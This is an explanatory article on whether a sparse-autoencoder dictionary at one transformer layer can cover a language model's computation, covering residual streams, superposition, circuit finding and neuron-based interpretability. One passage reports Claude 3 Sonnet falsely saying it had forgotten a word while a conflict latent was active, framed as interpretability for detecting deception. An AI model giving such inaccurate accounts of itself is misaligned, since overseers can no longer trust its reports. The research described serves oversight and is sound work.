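# The residual stream bottleneck argument: can a dictionary at one layer cover a language model?

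## How a transformer passes information between layers, and what a dictionary reads

The residual stream bottleneck argument belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind almost all current large language models. A transformer layer passes information to later layers only through a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Some researchers conclude that a learned dictionary of concepts for the stream at one layer captures everything that passes through it there. If they are right, a developer could check a model for signs of deception or dangerous knowledge by reading one layer, or a few.

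### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Each place in the sequence is a token position. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position. The embedding is the starting state of that position's residual stream, a vector that has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then updates the residual stream. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at each position into scores for the next token.

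Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The two updates in a layer are

$$y_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = y_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(y_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Attention uses the vectors at every position up to and including $i$ but changes only the vector at $i$, while the MLP uses only the vector at $i$ (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). In most models, each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the vector, with its scale adjusted, and the original stays in the stream. These equations omit that step, but Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) include it in *MoRFI*.

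Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, so the vector after layer $L$ is the embedding plus everything that the sublayers have added at that position:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\text{Attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

The residual stream is a running sum. A layer cut is the set of residual vectors at all positions at one layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the view of this sum as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. What layer 3 adds is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between adds its negative. The researchers saw hints of such cancellation. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase the information that activated them.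 Their experiments used toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the running sum is part of the architecture at any size.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but this does not guarantee what later layers will do with a vector in it. The stream is often called "linear", and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines what it is linear in. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10. The vector at layer 20 does not simply change by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because the MLPs and normalisation steps in between are nonlinear and now receive different inputs. The note adds that one can write even a network without residual connections as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight zero on all but the last.

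### One attention step

An attention sublayer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add up their outputs. Each head multiplies the residual vector at a position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These vectors are short, often with 64 or 128 entries. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at every position up to $i$. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average the values $v_j$, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average to the width of the stream: $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

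Suppose the text is "Mary said she", with one token per word, and a head's queries, keys and values have two entries each. At "she" the query is $(3, 0)$. The keys are $(1, 0)$ at "Mary", $(0, 1)$ at "said" and $(0, 0)$ at "she" itself. The dot products are 3, 0 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If the values are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, the weighted average is about $(1.82, 0.09)$, which comes almost entirely from the value at "Mary". $W_O$ expands this average to the width of the stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "she". This moves some information about Mary, perhaps her gender, two positions to the right.

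Queries and keys determine where the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. The key and value at "Mary" do not depend on which later position uses them, so when generating text, the model computes them once per layer and stores them in the KV cache.

### What stays inside a sublayer

The head adds only the expanded average to the stream. The weights 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 are part of the head's attention pattern and never enter the stream, so someone who sees $(1.82, 0.09)$ cannot tell whether the head put a weight of 0.91 on a value of $(2, 0)$ or half that weight on a value twice as large.

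The MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting entries are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A second matrix projects them back down to the width of the stream. With a residual vector of 4,096 entries, the MLP would have 16,384 neuron activations but add only 4,096 numbers to the stream, so many different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same addition.

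In general, nobody can recover attention patterns or neuron activations from the sum in the residual vector, even though the model has computed them. The literature often describes the vector more loosely. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) introduces it as a vector that encodes "everything the model has computed about the current token up to that layer", which is fine as shorthand but too strong if taken literally.

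### The word "bottleneck" in 2021

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a bottleneck activation, which they define as a lower-dimensional intermediate between two higher-dimensional activations. The stream is the only route from the neurons of one MLP to the neurons of another, and it is about a quarter as wide as either layer of neurons. The mismatch grows much larger over many layers. In their example, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier MLPs each have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 100 times as many in total, and the later MLPs have another 100 times as many. All the information passing between these two groups of neurons shares one vector per position.

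The value vectors inside attention are also called bottlenecks. A value vector is far narrower than the residual stream, and it is the only way a head moves information from one position to another, unless the model uses a second head with the same attention pattern.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" supplied the picture of the stream as a narrow channel, but it draws the opposite conclusion from that narrowness to the bottleneck argument's. It expects bottleneck activations to be "unusually challenging to interpret" and gives this as a major reason for not studying the stream directly, saying that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". The paper instead uses virtual weights, the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, which directly measure how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. It dates from 2021,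 about two years before the dictionaries that researchers now use to unpack the stream came into use for language models.

### Superposition

A residual vector is hard to read because its individual entries have no particular meaning. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches the stream to match, the model would behave identically but the entries would be entirely different. If the vector holds concepts, they must lie along directions that someone has to find.

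There may also be many more of them than the vector has entries. This is the hypothesis of superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in small artificial networks. Its starting point is that a network represents each feature (roughly, each concept it tracks) as a direction, and represents several at once by adding them up:

$$x \approx \sum_n a_n d_n$$

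where $d_n$ is the direction of feature $n$ and $a_n$ says how strongly it is present. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ exactly perpendicular directions. It has room for a number of almost perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with $m$. The price is interference: when one feature is present, the vector also looks slightly as if some others were.

Whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions, despite the interference, depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they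 seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small interference that remains. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real models.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a residual vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, researchers can try to learn that set from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this by rebuilding each residual vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Those directions and the rule for deciding which are active make up the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

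Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Their encoder computes an activation for each latent, and their decoder adds up the directions:

$$f_n = \text{ReLU}(e_n \cdot x + b_n), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{n=1}^{F} f_n d_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the vector with which the encoder tests for latent $n$, $d_n$ is the direction that the latent contributes, and $b_n$ and $c$ are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over many residual vectors:

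$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n f_n \|d_n\|$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Other SAEs get their sparsity differently. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, without a sparsity penalty in the loss.

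The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

An SAE of this kind processes the vector at each position in a layer cut separately. That vector contains information from other positions only if attention has already copied it there.

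### Five latents in three dimensions

In an example small enough to check by hand, the residual vector has three entries and the dictionary has five latents with invented labels. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder tests with the same unit-length directions that the decoder adds, and all offsets are zero. The input is $x = (2, 0.2, 1)$.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | Activation |
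|---|---|---|---|
| 1: French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2: legal language | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | −0.83 | 0 |
| 3: computer code | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) | −1.17 | 0 |
| 4: a question | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 5: a command | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and a researcher would read the vector as "a question in French". The reconstruction is $2 \cdot (1,0,0) + 1 \cdot (0,0,1) = (2, 0, 1)$, and the error is $(0, 0.2, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.04 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.34$.

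This dictionary allows a better answer than the encoder's. Switching on latent 2 at a strength of 0.17 would cut the squared error from 0.04 to 0.01 and add only 0.017 to the sparsity penalty. The encoder leaves latent 2 off because it tests each latent once, against the whole vector, and latent 2 fails that test. The encoder is a fast approximation to a search for the best sparse combination. Mendoza-Smith notes that this search is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

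In a French contract, latents 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2. Their directions, each multiplied by 2, add up to $(1, 1.73, 0)$. The encoder gives each latent an activation of 1 instead of 2, because the two directions partly cancel. If a text were equally a question and a command, latents 4 and 5 would add up to zero, because they point in opposite directions, and no dictionary could recover either one. The overlaps are far smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the dictionary still depends on few things being present at once.

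A latent is active when the residual vector points far enough along one learned direction. A person or another model then labels the latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues checked a few labels in two ways. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score how well the activating texts fitted the label, and they changed a latent's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Dimakopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on new facts, which made the models worse at recalling facts learned earlier. Reading only the middle layer of each model, they found single latents whose directions partly restored the lost recall when added to or subtracted from the residual stream.

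Results like these are good evidence that some latents correspond to something the model uses, but they don't show that the model is doing what an active latent represents. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception, and warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

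## The case for reading the residual stream at one layer

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the plainest statements of the bottleneck argument. The goal was to use fewer dictionaries to find circuits in a Google language model with nine billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts that can do a particular task more or less on its own, and here the parts were SAE latents. The post is an interim report from a research training programme, so it is best treated as early work.

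### Four dictionaries for a whole model

The existing method for finding such circuits took a lot of compute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2024) estimates which latents cause a behaviour and how those latents connect. The method needs three SAEs in every layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, so an 80-layer model such as Llama-70B needs 240. Caples and colleagues say the SAEs together usually have more parameters than the model itself. They instead used four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart.

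They justify the gaps with the bottleneck argument. An SAE on an MLP's output receives only what that MLP adds to the residual stream. The stream runs parallel to the MLP, and later layers read the sum of the two, so much of what they use may never have been in the MLP's output. Nothing runs parallel to the stream itself, so whatever layer 11 and the layers above it use must be in the residual vectors that leave layer 10.

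Replying to a critic under the post, Caples and colleagues put this more strongly: "To future layers, nothing other than these latents matter." The architecture doesn't guarantee this. The residual vectors hold everything that later layers use, but a dictionary captures only as much of each vector as it can reconstruct. The stronger claim is true in their experiments because they replaced the residual vector with the SAE's reconstruction at each of the four layers, so the layers above had nothing else to use. How much this shows about the original model depends on how well the altered model still performs.

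Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions at every sublayer would ruin a model's performance, because the errors accumulate. Marks and colleagues avoid this by adding each SAE's reconstruction error back as an error node, an extra part of the circuit that can't be interpreted, so the model runs as if no SAE were there. Caples and colleagues object that this makes bad dictionaries look better, because a worse SAE leaves more information in its error node and the circuit then appears to need fewer latents. They used only four SAEs, so they could leave out the error nodes and still recover much of the model's performance.

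### What they found in Gemma

They tested the method on four kinds of prompt.

| Task | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a key in a Python dictionary | `age = {"Bob": 12, "Tom": 19}`, then `age["Maria"]` | `Traceback`, the start of an error message |
| Look up a place in a Python list | `scores = [1, 4, 6, 8, 3, 6]`, then `scores[8]` | `Traceback` |
| Make a verb agree with its subject | "The carpenters that the dancers praise" | "are" |
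| Identify the indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |

Every prompt for a task follows the same template, so each token position has the same role in every prompt. For each latent at each position, a mask either keeps the latent's activation or replaces it with its average over all the prompts. Caples and colleagues trained the mask to keep few latents while matching the full model's preference for the correct answer over the incorrect one. Faithfulness is the performance of the resulting circuit divided by the full model's. For comparison, they built circuits with the method of Marks and colleagues, which scores latents one at a time and keeps those with high scores.

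The trained mask gave more faithful circuits for the same number of latents on every task. On the dictionary task, the older scoring method never reached 50% faithfulness. One of the trained circuits reached 95% with fewer than 20 latents in total.

The twenty or so latents in the circuit are the ones the model needs to tell one prompt from another within a template. Later layers use a much larger set. The latents outside the circuit are held at their averages, which Caples and colleagues chose so that the circuit could leave out whatever stays the same across prompts, such as a latent for "this is Python". If they had set the other latents to zero, the circuit would have needed all of those constant latents too.

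They also checked that the original model relies on the same latents. They drew five random sets of 14 latents from a 55-latent circuit for verb agreement and replaced each latent's value with its average, both in the circuit and in the full model. The circuit and the full model lost similar amounts of performance. When they replaced all 55, the full model could no longer tell the right verb form from the wrong one.

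The best evidence in the post is a bug in Gemma that Caples and colleagues predicted after reading four layers. The circuit for dictionary lookups depends heavily on latents that detect repeated tokens. If the name in the query has already appeared, the model gives a value, and if not, it predicts an error. But these latents respond to any repeated token, whether or not the earlier one was a key. Caples and colleagues therefore expected a mistake on a kind of input that was not in their template, a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values. When they looked up "Ethan" in one, Python would have returned an error, but Gemma gave 66% probability to "1", apparently the first digit of an age, and only 8% to "Traceback". With a normal dictionary, it had given the correct digit 95%. This is only one prompt, but few interpretability results lead to a prediction that could have failed.

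### What the method leaves out

Caples and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only which representations the model needs at each of the four layers, not how or when it computes them. In the indirect-object task, for example, the model reads "Mary" near the start and needs the name at the end, so the name must have a latent in all four dictionaries even if no layer in the middle does anything with it. The resulting circuit is large and contains many latents for individual names. Earlier research had traced this behaviour to attention heads that detect the repeated name and copy the other one, but those heads operate between the four layers, where the method does not show them. Caples and colleagues had chosen the task as a stress test and expected to do badly on it.

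One commenter gave the extreme case of a single SAE trained on the model's final layer. It would account for the model's behaviour almost perfectly, up to its reconstruction error, but give almost no insight into how the model arrived there. Caples and colleagues accept this, but defend the four dictionaries as readable checkpoints that let a researcher describe each block of ten layers by its input and output. As a remedy, they propose training an SAE on the difference between the stream at layer 20 and the stream at layer 10. A name that passes through unchanged would cancel out, leaving only what those ten layers had added. They had not yet built such SAEs or compared a few widely spaced dictionaries with many closely spaced ones.

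The same commenter called the claim that the residual stream holds everything later layers need "kind of trivial". The claim is easy to prove, and the proof shows what it does and doesn't establish.

### Why a layer cut determines the output

Take a text of $n$ tokens and write the layer cut after layer $\ell$ as

$$X^{(\ell)} = \big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_n^{(\ell)}\big)$$

By the two update equations for a transformer layer, each vector in the next cut depends only on vectors in the current cut, so for some fixed function $F_{\ell+1}$

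$$X^{(\ell+1)} = F_{\ell+1}\big(X^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The same holds for every layer above. If $U$ is the last step, which turns the final vectors into scores for the next token, then

$$\text{scores} = U\Big(F_L\big(\cdots F_{\ell+1}(X^{(\ell)})\cdots\big)\Big) = G_\ell\big(X^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The function $G_\ell$ contains the model's weights and its fixed rules about the order of positions. Layers 1 to $\ell$ affect its output only through $X^{(\ell)}$. If two texts of the same length produced identical cuts at layer 10, the model would make identical predictions for both, however differently the first ten layers had processed them. This is a Markov property, meaning that the past makes no further difference once the present state is given.

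The proof needs the vectors at all positions. Before the first layer, the vector at "she" is the same in "Mary said she" and "Tom said she", because it is just the embedding of "she". The predictions after "she" can still differ, because attention heads later copy information from the first position. Even at layer 10 or 30, the vector at "she" can lack information that a later head will copy from another position. The vector at one position is enough to determine the prediction there only after the last attention sublayer.

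The proof also holds for every $\ell$, including zero. The cut at layer 0 consists of the token embeddings, which amount to the text itself, and the text determines what the model does. If a complete set of causes were all that mattered, reading the prompt would be enough. Later layers can lose information about the text but never add any, because two texts that give the same cut at one layer give the same cut at every later layer.

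So the proof gives no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 0. But the information becomes more explicit with depth. By layer 20 a model may have computed that a piece of code has a security flaw and represented this along a direction that a dictionary can find. The embeddings of the same code already determine that fact, but nobody can read it directly from them. The case for a dictionary in the middle of a model therefore depends on what the model has made explicit by that layer, which only experiments can show.

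### Rebuilding the KV cache from the stream

Each key and value in the KV cache depends only on one residual vector and its position in the text, so anyone who has the vector that entered the layer can recompute them. The cache therefore doesn't bypass the residual stream, even though later positions use its keys and values long after the model computed them.

Engineers have used this fact to save memory. KV-Direct, a 2026 scheme, discards keys and values and rebuilds them from stored residual vectors. In *AnchorKV*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme and work out its overhead.

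The KV-Direct team compared rebuilt keys and values with cached ones in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In every layer with ordinary attention, the largest difference was exactly zero. All six models also generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In those layers the values matched but the keys did not, because the team's rebuild counted positions differently from the cache, not because information was stored elsewhere. Li and colleagues keep the position data alongside the vectors, and they report exact rebuilds in twelve models from six families.

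The KV-Direct team then tested the Markov property by patching. They ran SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?" At one layer, they replaced the residual vectors from the France question with those from the Australia question and let the run continue. The model answered "Canberra". The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distribution and that of the ordinary Australia run was zero, which means the two distributions were identical. They got the same result at each of the model's 30 layers and at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

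No other result was possible if the code was correct. After the swap, the remaining layers receive nothing from the French question, so the rest of the run is identical to the Australian run. The cache result was also guaranteed, since multiplying the same vector by the same matrix gives the same numbers. These experiments are a useful check on the equations, because a non-zero result would have exposed a route they omit. They are not evidence about dictionaries, because they used complete residual vectors and no SAE.

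### One stored vector per token

The KV-Direct team also claim that a single residual vector per token is enough to rebuild the keys and values at every layer. For Gemma 3 4B, that means storing 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. A reader could easily take this to mean that one vector contains what all 34 layers need in a directly usable form.

The keys at layer 20 are computed from the vectors that enter layer 20. If the program has stored only the vectors that enter layer 1, it has to run layers 1 to 19 again over the whole preceding text to get them. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between storage and repeated work. With one stored vector per token in a model of $L$ layers, the program repeats up to $L-1$ layers. To avoid all repetition, it must store a vector for every layer. In Gemma 3 4B that takes $34 \times 5 = 170$ KB per token, more than the cache it was meant to replace.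 In Llama 3.1 8B the vectors take 256 KB per token and the cache takes 128 KB. In these models several attention heads share the same keys and values, so a layer's keys and values take up less room than its residual vector.

The single-vector scheme stores the input to the first layer, which in these models is the token's embedding. The program could have looked up that embedding from the text, so one vector per token determines the rest of the model's computation only in the sense that the prompt does.

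The rebuilding also doesn't work downwards. A program can compute the keys and values for layer 21 and above from the cut after layer 20, but generally not those for layer 5. Li and colleagues therefore require the lowest stored layer to be no higher than the lowest layer they want to rebuild. This matters when reading a model as it generates text, because the first 20 layers at each new position use keys and values that the old layer-20 cut does not determine. The proof still holds for the longer text, because its layer cut includes the new position's vector. But a reading at the end of a prompt doesn't determine what the model will represent fifty tokens later.

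### Why researchers choose the middle

If the architecture gives no reason to prefer one layer, the choice depends on practical considerations. Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for placing their dictionaries halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP's layer of neurons, so an SAE on it takes less compute to train and run. They expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract features. And because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, it should bring together features that the model has spread over several of them, a problem known as cross-layer superposition. A dictionary there would still miss features that later layers help to represent.

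Their results support the guess about abstraction. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. The SAEs were trained only on text, yet some latents also responded to images of what they represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent for security flaws was active both on discussions of such flaws and on code containing them. All three dictionaries read the same layer, though, so the results don't show whether a slightly earlier or later layer would have done as well.

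Saving computation is a strong reason to read only one layer. Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features even in the one layer they studied. They estimate that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take more computation than training the model did. A developer who insists on a complete dictionary for every layer may therefore end up with no dictionaries at all. This gives researchers good reason to hope that one layer is enough, but it doesn't show that it is.

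There is also some direct evidence that one layer can be informative about honesty. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context, and the model replied that it had forgotten. Just before that reply, a latent they had labelled as internal conflict or dilemma was active. When they forced this latent to twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They had not been looking for a conflict latent. Researchers train a linear probe, the usual alternative, to detect one concept, so they have to think of the concept first. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but it only has to be trained once, and it then provides millions of candidate latents, including some for concepts its users would not have thought of.

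In this case they already knew that the reply was false, so they knew where to look. An auditor who doesn't know this has to decide which of several hundred active latents to examine. Still, this success makes the bottleneck argument attractive because the conflict latent was in the one layer they read, and changing it changed the model's reply.

### The premises of the full claim

The strongest version of the claim is that a good enough dictionary for the residual stream at one layer covers the whole model. This version requires four premises.

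1. Nothing bypasses the stream. Everything that the layers above the chosen one use reaches them through the residual vectors at that layer.
2. The reading covers every token position, including the positions that the model adds as it writes.
3. The dictionary keeps what the vectors hold. If $\hat{X}^{(\ell)}$ is the reconstructed layer cut, then $G_\ell(\hat{X}^{(\ell)})$ is close to $G_\ell(X^{(\ell)})$, and the difference contains nothing that the reader needed to see.
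4. Knowing the contents of the stream is enough for the reader's purpose.

The proof about layer cuts covers only part of this. It shows that the complete vectors at all positions together determine the output, assuming that nothing bypasses the stream, which is true of any model that follows the standard equations. The proof does not cover a dictionary's reconstruction, which is a different set of vectors. A small error in $\hat{X}^{(\ell)}$ does not guarantee a small error in the output, because the layers above are nonlinear and may be sensitive to the part that is missing.

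Researchers therefore have to measure whether a dictionary keeps enough information, for each dictionary and each kind of text. Caples and colleagues have measured this for a handful of templated tasks. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the residual vectors, which leaves as much as 35% unexplained.

Whether the last premise holds depends on what the reader wants to know. The active latents at one layer may show whether a model has recognised a name or detected a flaw in a piece of code. Caples and colleagues do not claim that these latents are enough to show how the model did so, and for the sentence about Mary and John, their four dictionaries mostly show the names being carried through the residual stream.

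## Three views that reject or limit the argument

Researchers reject the bottleneck argument, or accept only a weaker form of it, for three reasons. Some hold that even a complete record of a model's states does not explain its computation. Others think that learned dictionaries describe a model in the wrong units. A third group says that how much of a model one needs to read depends on one's purpose in reading it.

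### States and mechanisms

The commenter who raised the final-layer case against Caples and colleagues objected to skipping layers, not to reading the residual stream. A dictionary on the last layer alone shows what can go wrong when layers are skipped.

After the last layer, the model only has to turn each residual vector into scores for the next token. Suppose an SAE reconstructs this vector almost perfectly. For the sentence about Mary and John, its most active latent could be labeled "the next word is Mary". Researchers often test a dictionary by splicing, which means replacing an activation with its reconstruction during a run and checking whether the model behaves as before. This dictionary would pass easily, but someone reading it would learn only that the model is about to write "Mary", which anyone can find out by running the model.

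Splicing measures how much useful information a dictionary keeps, but a dictionary can keep nearly all of it while explaining almost nothing. A dictionary in the middle of the model explains more, because its latents can represent things that the output doesn't show. It still describes only the model's state at that layer, so the reader has to guess how the layers below produced it.

The guess can be wrong because different computations can produce the same state on every prompt that a researcher tries. For example, two models might both activate a latent for security flaws at layer 20. One follows user input through the code to an unsafe function call, while the other recognises the style of old tutorials, which were the usual source of flawed code in its training data. The latent is active on the same examples in both models when the test set is full of old tutorials, but only in the first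 model on modern code with the same flaw. A researcher who understood layers 1 to 20 could predict this difference, but one who had only the latent would discover it only by happening to test modern code with the flaw.

A reader can also miss an intermediate step. If layer 12 writes a feature, layer 15 uses it and layer 17 erases it, the feature is absent from the cuts after layers 10 and 20. The later cut still contains the feature's effects, so it holds all the information that the layers above use, but it doesn't show what caused those effects. The commenter preferred something closer to crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once.

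Researchers set themselves this standard when they first applied dictionaries to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic (2023) hoped to reason about a whole network by understanding "the function of each component, and how they interact". The latents at one layer are at best a list of components, which doesn't show how they interact.

States can still be good evidence about mechanisms, as Caples and colleagues showed when they predicted a bug in Gemma. But they had first tested which latents mattered. Without such tests, a list of active latents at one layer is compatible with many more mechanisms.

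### Neurons as an alternative to latents

The neurons inside an MLP offer another way to break up what a model computes. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w_k$, which is one column of the matrix that projects back down to the width of the stream. Apart from a constant that some models include, the MLP's output is

$$\text{MLP}(y) = \sum_k a_k(y)\, w_k$$

where $a_k(y)$ is the activation of neuron $k$. An SAE's reconstruction is also a weighted sum of directions, but this sum is exact. Nobody has to train a second network to get it, and it has no reconstruction error.

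Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, in which the same neurons represent several unrelated features, which a dictionary is meant to separate.

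Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that this explanation was mostly a mistake. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the evidence he now rejects. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, and it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

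Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated concepts. Instead, they represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

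His numbers for language models are more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (each neuron has two, its positive and negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its first one during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

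A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs on each run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test compared passages with random text, which is easier than comparing them with text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

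In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons as a basis for interpretability by looking at what each one adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

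They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This suggests that people who read the residual stream could reuse some labels from one layer at another.

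In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether neurons are useful for safety work. They report that neurons are generally better than keyword and similarity searches at identifying harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Their main advantage here is that they need no additional training or labels.

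If neurons are the right unit, a dictionary on the residual stream is in the wrong place. An MLP adds only its neurons' combined output to the stream, and one generally can't tell from that sum which neurons were active. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the activations from the residual vector that enters the MLP, but they would have to do this in every layer. Even then, they would miss what the attention heads do, because attention heads have no neurons.

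### The reception of Cammarata's essay

The warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. This is a reason not to count the praise as independent support, though it may still be right. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, was enthusiastic too, but cautioned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

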